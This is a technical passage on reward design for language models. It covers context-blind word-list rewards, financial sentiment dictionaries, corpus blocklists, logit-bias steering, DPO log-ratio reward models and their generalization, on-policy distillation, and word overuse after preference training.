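This protection disappears as scores grow relative to the penalty. With the more usual $\beta = 0.05$, a score of −1 multiplies the odds of "kill" by about two billionths, so the policy almost never writes it in either text. Positive scores also apply regardless of context. With $\beta = 0.5$, a score of +1 for "thanks" raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.07, whether the text is a letter of condolence or a reply to a favor. With $\beta = 0.05$, the policy would write "thanks" almost every time the starting model gave it a 1% chance.

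Another objection is that the training prompts may cover few topics. The derivation treats each prompt separately, so it determines the best policy only for prompts that appear in training. If none of those prompts are about computers, the effect on technical answers depends on how the network generalizes.

Some evidence suggests that changes spread well beyond the training prompts. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) studied definitions of homonyms, words with several unrelated meanings. It trained Llama 3.1 8B with Direct Preference Optimization, which fits the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Although all the training prompts asked for simple language, definitions of 98 words that had not appeared in training became more complete for both ordinary prompts and "explain like I'm five" prompts. However, the model learned a general skill, and a change in the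 frequency of a single word may spread differently. The experiment also suggests that preferences between whole responses can teach a model to handle several senses of a word.

The third objection is that a developer can repair the list, for example by adding phrases. Suppose "kill the process" gets a bonus of 1, which cancels the penalty, and the starting model continues "kill" with "the process" 70% of the time in the technical answer. The odds of "kill" then fall only to 0.74 times their starting value, and its probability goes from 0.60 to 0.53. But "kill the frozen process" and "kill that job" still lose a point, so the policy also moves toward the listed wording, and the share of "kill" that continues with "the process" rises from 70% to about 95%.

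Another fix is to label each word with its sense and score each sense separately. Lekkas, Schneider-Kamp and Augenstein (2020), in *Multi-Sense Language Modelling*, built a model that predicts each next word together with its sense, and found the task very difficult. Better models make this labeling easier, but the labels depend on context, so the reward is no longer a word list. Scoring by sense would also still treat "kill" the same way in a threat, a crime novel and a news report about a murder, because the word has the same sense in all three.

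### Word lists as measures of text

Researchers who used word lists to measure the tone of existing text met the same problem. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) examined 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Earlier studies had measured the tone of business texts with a list of negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which was made for psychology and sociology. In the annual reports, 73.8% of the list's negative count came from words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost" and "capital". "Vice" mostly referred to vice-presidents. "Cancer" was among the most common "negative" words in the pharmaceutical industry, and "mine" made up more than a quarter of the negative count in one mining company's report.

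Loughran and McDonald compiled a new list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance. They sorted companies by their share of negative words and found no clear relation to stock returns around the filing date with the Harvard list, but a strong one with the new list. The new list still gives each word one fixed meaning, and they note that words with several meanings make a perfect list impossible. They allowed for context only by not counting a positive word if "not", "no" or one of four similar words appeared among the three words before it.

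One of their results favors word lists. When they gave less weight to very common words, the Harvard list and the new list produced similar results. Errors on individual words can matter little in an average over thousands of documents, but they matter more in training, because every occurrence of a wrongly scored word pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Loughran and McDonald also decided against a short list of the words that best predicted returns, because managers who knew of it would systematically avoid those words. A policy in training likewise avoids any word with a negative score. Their remedy was a list so long that avoidance becomes difficult. In training, a longer list would make the problem worse, because the policy would avoid each added word in all its senses.

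The Harvard list was not unusually bad. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, Loughran and McDonald (2015) judged that Diction, a common program for assessing business documents, probably misclassified about 83% of the optimistic words and 70% of the pessimistic words in a large sample of annual reports. "Not" and "no" made up more than 45% of the pessimistic count. Word scores can also go out of date. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that the negative words on Loughran and McDonald's list became less negative in annual reports over time.

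Blocklists, which ban any text that contains a listed word, have affected language models more directly. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web pages that Google used to train its T5 model, leaves out every page with a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the corpus with and without this filter, which had removed about 30 million documents. When the researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The filter removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists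 to build such corpora. Blocklists also miss harmful pages that avoid the listed words, as *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) points out.

A system that can use context may still act like a word list if its training data never require it to use context. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which people labeled as toxic or not. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and there were too few harmless examples for the network to learn to distinguish harmless uses of the word from toxic ones.

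Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the uses of such identity terms. A summed measure of how much false alarms varied from term to term fell from 74.13 to 52.94, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The remedy worked because the added passages were labeled correctly. It would fail with a word-list reward, because each new technical prompt would be another chance for a response to lose a point for a harmless "kill".

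### Steering with word scores

A language model computes a number called a logit for each token, then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Adding −2 to the logit of "kill" therefore multiplies its odds by 0.135, as in the worked example. Apart from the continuation term, training to the optimum under a word list is equivalent to adding $w/\beta$ to the logits at every step. Several methods add such terms directly, without changing the model's weights, and their results suggest what a word-list reward could achieve.

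*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tried two word-based methods on GPT-2. One added a fixed offset to each token's logit, learned from toxic and non-toxic text. The other gave words on a blocklist a probability of zero, using the same public list as the web corpus. The researchers sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic. For toxic prompts this was 88% with the unchanged model, 80% with the offsets and 81% with the blocklist. For harmless prompts the figures were 48%, 39% and 43%. Further training on non-toxic text, which can change the model's behavior in context, reduced the rate to 59% for toxic prompts and 23% for harmless ones. An automatic classifier judged toxicity, and the paper warns that it may rely too much on individual words. This may have favored the word-based methods, yet they had little effect.

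Stronger offsets create problems of their own. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) raises the logits of tokens that a statistical table associates with a desired style. On one task with Llama 3.1 8B, an offset of 1.0 had little effect, and 1.5 worked best. Offsets of 2.0 and 2.5 produced tokens that were typical of the style but fit the context less well, and the text became less fluent and further from the desired style.

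*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used word lists in another way. Its simplest version takes a list of words for a topic, such as science or religion, and computes the log of their total probability as the next token:

$$\log p(\text{topic}) = \log \sum_{i} p(w_i).$$

The method adjusts the model's internal representation of the text so far, rather than the logits, in the direction that increases this quantity. Human judges found 46.9% of the resulting passages on topic, compared with 11.1% for unchanged GPT-2. In a separate comparison, directly reweighting the output words reached 35.7%, while the method reached 47.8% with an extra step that picked the best of several samples. That step had added about five points elsewhere, so it probably does not account for the whole gap.

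The adjusted model also used related words that were not on the list. In one science passage, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". Fine-tuning also changes a network's internal computations, so a score for "kill" could change how often the model uses related words that have no score. The formula for the best policy does not predict this effect, because it assumes a perfectly flexible policy and describes only the end of training.

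### One learned bias per token

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learned a fixed offset for every token in the vocabulary and added the same offsets to the logits at every step, leaving the model's weights unchanged. These offsets could not depend on context, even though the reward judged the finished response, mainly by whether the final answer was correct. With a word-list reward, the reward itself ignores context.

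The offsets were learned from the tokens in correct responses sampled from the unchanged model. Each appearance of a token counted in inverse proportion to the probability the model had given it, so a token written with probability 0.1 counted ten times as much as one written with probability 1. This kept common tokens from scoring well just for being common. A token's offset is the logarithm of its total, after some smoothing for rare tokens.

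On MATH, a set of competition problems, the offsets raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.3% to 33.1%, a small but clear gain over 5,000 test problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain was three more correct answers. Conventional fine-tuning with GRPO, which adjusted about 10 million parameters instead of 128,000, reached 31.1% on GPQA, one more correct answer than with the offsets.

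The difference was much larger when the goal was to shorten answers without losing accuracy. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer on MATH.

| | Unchanged | Fixed offsets | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

Cohen and colleagues prove that fixed offsets match the best policy exactly if the ideal correction to the logits is the same after every prefix, up to a constant added to all tokens. They also bound the loss when this holds only approximately. For a reward between 0 and 1 and responses of $T$ tokens, the gain in average reward is at least

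$$V_0\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta}) - \varepsilon\sqrt{T/8},$$

where $V_0$ is the average variance of the reward across the unchanged model's responses to a prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the offsets and the ideal correction. The variance of such a reward cannot exceed 0.25. With 1,024 tokens, the bound therefore guarantees a gain only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.022. If the ideal correction for "kill" were −2 in threats and 0 in technical answers, a compromise of −1 would be off by 1 in both. The measured gains are thus an experimental result that the theorem does not explain.

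The learned offsets mostly affect the form of an answer. Of the 5,739 tokens that appeared in the adjusted model's responses under the accuracy reward, the offsets made 137 more likely and 5,602 less likely. The tokens made more likely include the end-of-text marker, "Answer", small digits and mathematical formatting. Those made less likely include "Question", "Lesson", "Moreover", first names such as "Alice", and fragments of web pages. The grader counted an answer as wrong if it could not extract a final result, so stating the result clearly and then stopping can raise accuracy even if the mathematics doesn't improve.

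Some offsets look like accidents of the data. "America" became more likely, perhaps because of the phrase "Mathematical Association of America", while words such as "Equation" and "calculus" became less likely. Cohen and colleagues explain that these mathematical words began long digressions more often than direct answers. An offset based on that average penalizes "Equation" even when the solution needs an equation. The offsets for shorter answers discouraged "Check", which removes useful verification along with padding. Fixed offsets cannot select the right theorem for a problem or determine which steps are safe to skip.

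### Measuring the change by sense

A brief literature search found no experiment that trains a language model on a word list and then measures the change separately for each sense of a word. The closest was *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), which fine-tuned a model to use a particular word, or at least one word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics. The reward was 1 if the text contained such a word and 0 otherwise. Like a sum of per-word scores, this reward ignores context. The experiments measured how often the model earned the reward, how far it moved from the starting model and how varied its texts were, but did not distinguish between senses. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that toxic word roots became much rarer after training on detoxified text, but a count of roots cannot show whether abusive or harmless uses account for the drop.

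The claim that a word-list reward changes a word in all its senses therefore rests on the derivation and on related evidence from word lists, steering and fixed offsets. A simple, direct test would be to fine-tune a model with a reward that scores a single word, then compare the word's log-odds before and after training at prefixes that call for different senses. The derivation predicts a shift of $w/\beta$ for every sense, apart from differences in what follows the word. Because a real network may not reach the optimum or may generalize unevenly, the test should include prompts like those in training and prompts on unrelated subjects.

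## Reward models that add up token log-probabilities

A word-list reward ignores context because each word has one fixed score. The log-ratio reward is also a sum over tokens, but each term depends on everything written before the token, so it can express any preference between whole responses. But it often ranks responses less accurately than a reward model that scores the finished text, especially when the responses are worded differently from the training examples. The main cause seems to be how training changes individual token probabilities, rather than the use of a sum.

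### From the best policy back to its reward

Training on human comparisons usually means fitting a reward model, then training a policy to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged these two steps. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For any reward $r$, this formula multiplies each response's starting probability by the exponential of $r(x,y)/\beta$ and divides by the constant $Z(x)$.

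Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The best policy for a reward therefore determines that reward, apart from the last term. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, but its value is the same for all responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. Write $\ell_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio, the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. For each preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, DPO minimizes

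$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big).$$

The DPO loss is the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's own log-ratio as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward matches some log-ratio reward up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue.

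The labelers judge whole responses, but the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the reward is too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Each term scores a token given the tokens before it, so the reward can handle "not bad". Suppose the reference model gives "good" and "bad" a probability of 0.5 each, after both "very" and "not". Labelers choose "very good" over "very bad" 80% of the time, and "not bad" over "not good" equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when the policy gives "good" a probability of 0.8 after "very" and 0.2 after "not". The word "good" then scores 0.47 after "very" and −0.92 after "not". A small $\beta$ turns a moderate preference into near certainty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an exact fit to the same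 80% preference would need odds of about a million to one in favor of the preferred word.

### Whether the token terms carry credit

The DPO loss does not indicate which tokens made a response better. Each update pushes the log-probability of every token in the preferred response up and that of every token in the rejected one down, all with the same weight. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argued in *From r to Q* that the token terms of a DPO-trained model perform credit assignment.

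Their argument treats each prefix as a state and each next token as an action, without discounting. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to a sum of token rewards, and that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end marker. It also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal under the KL penalty. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of prefix $s$ under this policy, with the penalty included, and let $s'$ be the prefix after adding token $a$. Then

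$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

A token's log-ratio is therefore its reward plus the change it makes in the value of the prefix. Summing the log-ratios over a whole response cancels the intermediate values, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt alone. If the only reward comes at the end, each earlier token's log-ratio equals the change in value it causes.

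In the question about Australia's capital, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 1$. After "It is", the starting model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each. The value before the city is $\ln(0.5e + 0.5)$, or 0.62, and the best policy writes "Canberra" 73% of the time. The log-ratio is 0.38 for "Canberra", −0.62 for "Sydney" and 0 for every other token. All the credit goes to the city, whereas GRPO gave every token of a correct answer the same advantage.

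The total rewards of responses usually don't determine the scores of individual tokens. The log-ratio form allows only one way to split each total among the tokens, because the policy's next-token probabilities must sum to one after every prefix. But these scores measure how much each token changes the reward the response is likely to receive, so they can penalize a word that a reader would not fault, as with "bank" in the sentence about a muddy riverbank.

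A token can also have a negative score without being a bad token. *From r to Q* points out that the average log-ratio over text from the reference model is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it is negative once the policy differs from the reference model. When developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, DPO should therefore lower the probability of those responses too, while still raising it relative to that of the rejected ones.

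The identity describes an exact optimum. As evidence that real training comes close, the researchers show text colored by the token scores of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, someone asks whether to negotiate a job offer of 38k. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the salary to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. Both errors stood out in the token scores, which changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is a hand-picked example with no measured error rate, and the researchers call for a larger study.

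A less direct test used beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses and extends them in parallel. If a DPO policy's probabilities encode the value of partial responses, a search for likely responses should also find good ones. Searching with five beams raised the model's win rate, the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries, by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell.

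Later methods use such token scores in further training. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-ratios from one DPO run to set how far each token's probability may move from the reference model's in the next. Its win rates were up to 6.2 points higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered DPO's own token scores too weakly guided. Their *T-REG* computes a second set of scores by comparing each token's probability under a prompt to improve the response with its probability under a prompt to make it worse, then trains the DPO scores to agree with them. Its gains over DPO were up to 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 on Arena-Hard. Reinforced Token Optimization and PRIME also use log-ratios as rewards for individual tokens. Better benchmark results suggest that the scores contain useful information, but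 they do not show that the highest-scoring tokens caused a response to be preferred.

### Two ways to compute a reward from the same model

Like any reward model, a log-ratio reward can also rank responses that the policy did not write. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared it with the usual design on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On data like the training set, the two were about equally accurate, and the usual reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the usual model was more accurate in more than 90%. Across five kinds of change in the data, the log-ratio reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

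The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO and ran two more rounds in which a reward model chose the preferred responses. The win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the usual reward model, but only to 11.1% with the log-ratio reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Only the calculation of the reward differed. One model used the log-ratio. The other used a linear head, a list of learned weights applied to the hidden representation of the finished response, which is the vector of numbers that the network computes after processing the text:

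$$r_{\text{head}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle.$$

Here $u$ is the list of weights, $h_{x,y}$ is the representation, and the brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

### How one comparison changes other rewards

Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$ changes the reward of a different response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. To keep the mathematics tractable, they held the hidden representations fixed. For the linear head, the change is

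$$\Delta r_{\text{head}} = \eta g\, \langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number, larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The reward of $y'$ rises if its representation resembles that of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. The words affect the result only through these representations. Because representations tend to reflect meaning, the preference can carry over to a response with entirely different words.

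For the log-ratio reward, the calculation compares every position in $y'$ with every position in the training responses. To first order in the step size, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{ratio}} \approx \eta g \beta^2 \big[S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \rho_{kj}(v)\, \langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},\, h_{x,v_{<j}} \rangle.$$

The coefficient depends on the particular tokens:

$$\rho_{kj}(v) = \mathbf{1}[y'_k = v_j] - \pi(y'_k \mid x, v_{<j}) - \pi(v_j \mid x', y'_{<k}) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid x', y'_{<k})\,\pi(a \mid x, v_{<j}).$$

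The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. When they match, $\rho$ is positive, but it can be negative when they differ, particularly if each token would be likely in the other's place. This is often true of good synonyms, so rewarding one can lower the reward of the other.

Suppose a prompt asks for agreement or disagreement in one word, and the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". The model's vocabulary also includes "sure" and "nope". A small training step raises the logit of "yes" by $\varepsilon$, lowers that of "no" by $\varepsilon$, and leaves the other logits unchanged. Converting the logits into probabilities then changes every log-probability, including those of "sure" and "nope".

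| | yes | sure | no | nope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in log-probability, in multiples of $\varepsilon$ | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

"Sure" loses reward although it means the same as "yes", because raising the probability of "yes" lowers that of "sure". "Nope" loses exactly as much, so this step doesn't change the difference between the log-ratio rewards of "sure" and "nope". With a linear head, the same comparison would raise the reward of "sure" above that of "nope" if their representations differed in the same direction as those of "yes" and "no".

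### The single-token theorem

Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about this mechanism for a restricted case. The hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is one token long, and both kinds of reward model can fit the training comparisons perfectly. Training uses gradient descent with a small enough step size. The test compares single-token responses that did not appear in the training set.

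Both models learn the training comparisons perfectly, but the log-ratio model's accuracy on the new tokens stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training, however well the representations capture meaning. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row of weights in the last layer. Training on a comparison between two tokens changes only their two rows, so the gap between the rewards of any two unseen tokens remains zero.

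The linear head uses a single set of weights for all responses. As training continues, these weights come to point in the same direction as the separator that divides the training comparisons with the widest margin. The head then correctly ranks every new pair that this separator ranks correctly. Its accuracy can reach 100%, but only if the representations place the new responses on the correct sides of the separator.

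Unlike the theorem's setting, real training changes the hidden representations, so comparing "yes" with "no" could also affect "sure". Real responses also have many tokens, most of which occur somewhere in the training set. The theorem therefore establishes a tendency in only one part of the network, and experiments are needed to measure how much of it remains in ordinary training.

### Agreeing in other words

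The first experiment used statements from a collection of personality questions. The researchers wrote four responses that express agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement on 80 statements, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Training updated all the models' weights.

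With the original responses, both kinds of reward model ranked every pair correctly, including pairs for 40 new statements. The researchers then substituted paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The linear head still ranked every pair correctly. The log-ratio reward's accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training statements and 0.019 on the new ones, averaged over four models with three training runs each.

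Guessing would have given 0.5, so the log-ratio models consistently gave the wrong paraphrase the higher reward. The choice of phrases may explain this. Two of the four disagreeing training responses began with "My", and so did both agreeing paraphrases. Training that made "My" a less likely opening would have lowered the reward of the paraphrases that should have won. A different set of paraphrases might give a less extreme figure, but the linear head made no errors on this set.

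### Six models on chat and mathematics

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In one setting they trained on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chat responses, and in the other on 1,000 comparisons of solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics collection. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. Further tests came from the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six models.

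| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
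| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat, all four versions | 47–49% | 43–48% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on chat, the linear head was ahead in all 18 runs on both the original and the paraphrased chat responses. But both kinds of reward lost almost the same amount from paraphrasing, 6.5 and 6.7 points, and the linear head lost more than the log-ratio reward from translation. The log-ratio reward was already about 10 points behind on the original wording. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to the test responses, which resemble the training data in content but use different words. Their explanation is plausible, but Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data, so its size probably depends on the data and training settings.

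Training on mathematics gives clearer evidence. Both kinds of reward were 97% accurate on new pairs from RewardMATH. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the linear head reached 98.8%, while the log-ratio reward did little better than guessing. The researchers treat the shift from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change of wording within one subject, but the two collections of solutions may differ in other ways.

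When the subject changed between training and testing, the log-ratio reward often did as well as the linear head or better. It led on code in both settings, and after training on chat it beat the linear head by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics. It failed the same test after training on mathematics, so neither kind of reward is more reliable on every kind of unfamiliar data. Some apparent ties mean little, such as the one on chat after mathematics training, where both kinds were at or below chance. The paper does not explain why the log-ratio reward wins where it does.

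### The rival explanation from generation

Before this work, some researchers had suggested that log-ratio rewards do worse because they are harder to learn. Raising a response's reward also raises its probability, so the model seems to have to learn to write correct responses as well as recognize them, and for many problems finding a solution is much harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues proved that a model can learn to check responses without learning to write correct ones. If we multiply the starting model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale all the probabilities so they sum to 1, every correct response has a reward exactly $\delta$ above every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If it started at one in a trillion and $\delta/\beta = 5$,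 it rises to at most about 150 in a trillion, and the model will practically never write a correct response.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in large networks. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 networks of ten points distinguished valid from invalid routes in new networks 99.3% of the time with the log-ratio reward and 98.0% with a linear head. But when asked to write routes, the log-ratio model produced no valid ones, even for the training networks.

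The need to generate responses therefore can't be a general explanation for poor ranking. This result leaves open whether the difference between writing and checking affects the quality of DPO-trained policies, which is separate from how well their log-ratios rank other responses.

### Why the sum is not the cause

Two more variants help locate the problem. In the first, the researchers applied the linear head to the average of the hidden representations at all positions in the response. Because the head is linear, this reward is an average of prefix-dependent token scores, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \langle u, h_{x,y_{\le t}} \rangle$. It behaved much like the ordinary linear head. In the second, they removed the reference model from the log-ratio, and that reward's weakness remained. Combining scores from many positions therefore does not by itself make a reward sensitive to wording. This check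 used only one 8-billion-parameter model, trained on chat.

The other variant asked the language model whether the response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is a judgment of the response rather than part of it. The variant reached 66.7% on paraphrased chat and 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after training on mathematics. These scores were much closer to the linear head's than to the log-ratio's.

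With enough varied comparisons, a log-ratio reward could in principle learn every paraphrase, whereas a word list cannot score "not bad" correctly however much data is used to build it. But each comparison most directly changes the probabilities of the two wordings compared, and has less effect on other ways to express the same judgment. More varied training responses might therefore help.

### A teacher's log-ratio as a dense reward

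DPO learns its log-ratio from preferences. On-policy distillation obtains one from an existing model, the teacher, which is usually stronger than the policy in training, the student. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens after the same prefix. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting reward as

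$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token with probability 0.5 under the student and 0.05 under the teacher scores −2.30. If the teacher's probability is 0.9 instead, the score is +0.59. The formula is that of a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, but with the teacher in place of the starting model and no other reward. The average score is never positive, and is zero only when the student matches the teacher.

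Because the reward depends on the student's current probabilities, it can train the student to produce a mixture of responses, which no fixed reward can make the unique optimum. Suppose the teacher answers "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, while the student answers "heads" 70% of the time. "Heads" then scores −0.34 and "tails" +0.51, which pushes the student toward an even split.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes this calculation, which scores only the tokens the student wrote, as the most common version. It uses each token's log-ratio as that token's advantage, ignoring how the token affects later disagreement with the teacher. However, once the student matches the teacher, every log-ratio is zero and the training signal disappears.

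On-policy distillation is attractive in practice because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced the Qwen3 developers' finding that distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. A summary by jianyuh (2026), *On Policy Distillation*, puts the efficiency gain at 50 to 100 times. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using this or a closely related method.

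The teacher can also be a version of the student. LMSYS (2026) used on-policy distillation to transfer shorter reasoning from a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to the base model. The log-ratio was the only reward, so training did not check whether answers were correct, but performance stayed about the same.

Whether this reward's sensitivity to wording is a flaw depends on the aim. If the aim is to imitate the teacher, a penalty on phrases the teacher rarely uses is correct. If the aim is to solve problems, the same penalty can discourage a valid solution that differs from the teacher's approach, and a mistake to which the teacher assigns high probability can score well. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore stresses checking the teacher's reliability on text written by the student. Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*,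 found that the standard objective makes responses less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain. The method can also be brittle on long tasks, according to jianyuh.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, address the reliability problem for agents. The agent first completes a task without help. A frozen copy of the same model then receives written advice about that kind of task and rescores the tokens the agent wrote. Raw log-probabilities vary with context length and position in the task, which makes them hard to compare across steps, so the method subtracts each step's average score from the scores of its tokens. The scores in a step then sum to zero, so they shift credit between tokens without changing the total reward.

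A high probability may only mean that a phrase is familiar, so the method also checks whether the advised copy's confidence predicts success. It compares the average returns of similar attempts in which the copy was more or less confident. It then gives the token scores more weight if higher confidence goes with higher returns, and less if it goes with lower returns. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains on long tasks across three interactive benchmarks. The agent needs the written advice only during training.

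## Word habits learned from whole-response judgments

A person who reads a finished response can tell a threat to kill someone from advice to kill a frozen program. It may therefore seem that training on whole-response judgments must teach a model to use words only where they fit. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The judge takes account of the context in which each word appears.
2. The reward model learns to score what the judge responded to.
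3. The policy learns where the rewarded behavior fits and keeps it there.

A whole-response score can depend on the context in which a word appears, but it doesn't have to. For example, the number of times "delve" appears in an answer is a score of the whole answer, but it counts every use equally, whatever the context.

### Do human judges favor certain words?

Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so a tic is a form of context-blind behavior. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether such habits come from human preferences.

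They first compared two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Meta trained the Base version only to predict text, and trained the Instruct version further on instructions and, through DPO, on preferences. Both versions wrote continuations for the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base continuations and 51.4 times in the Instruct ones. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

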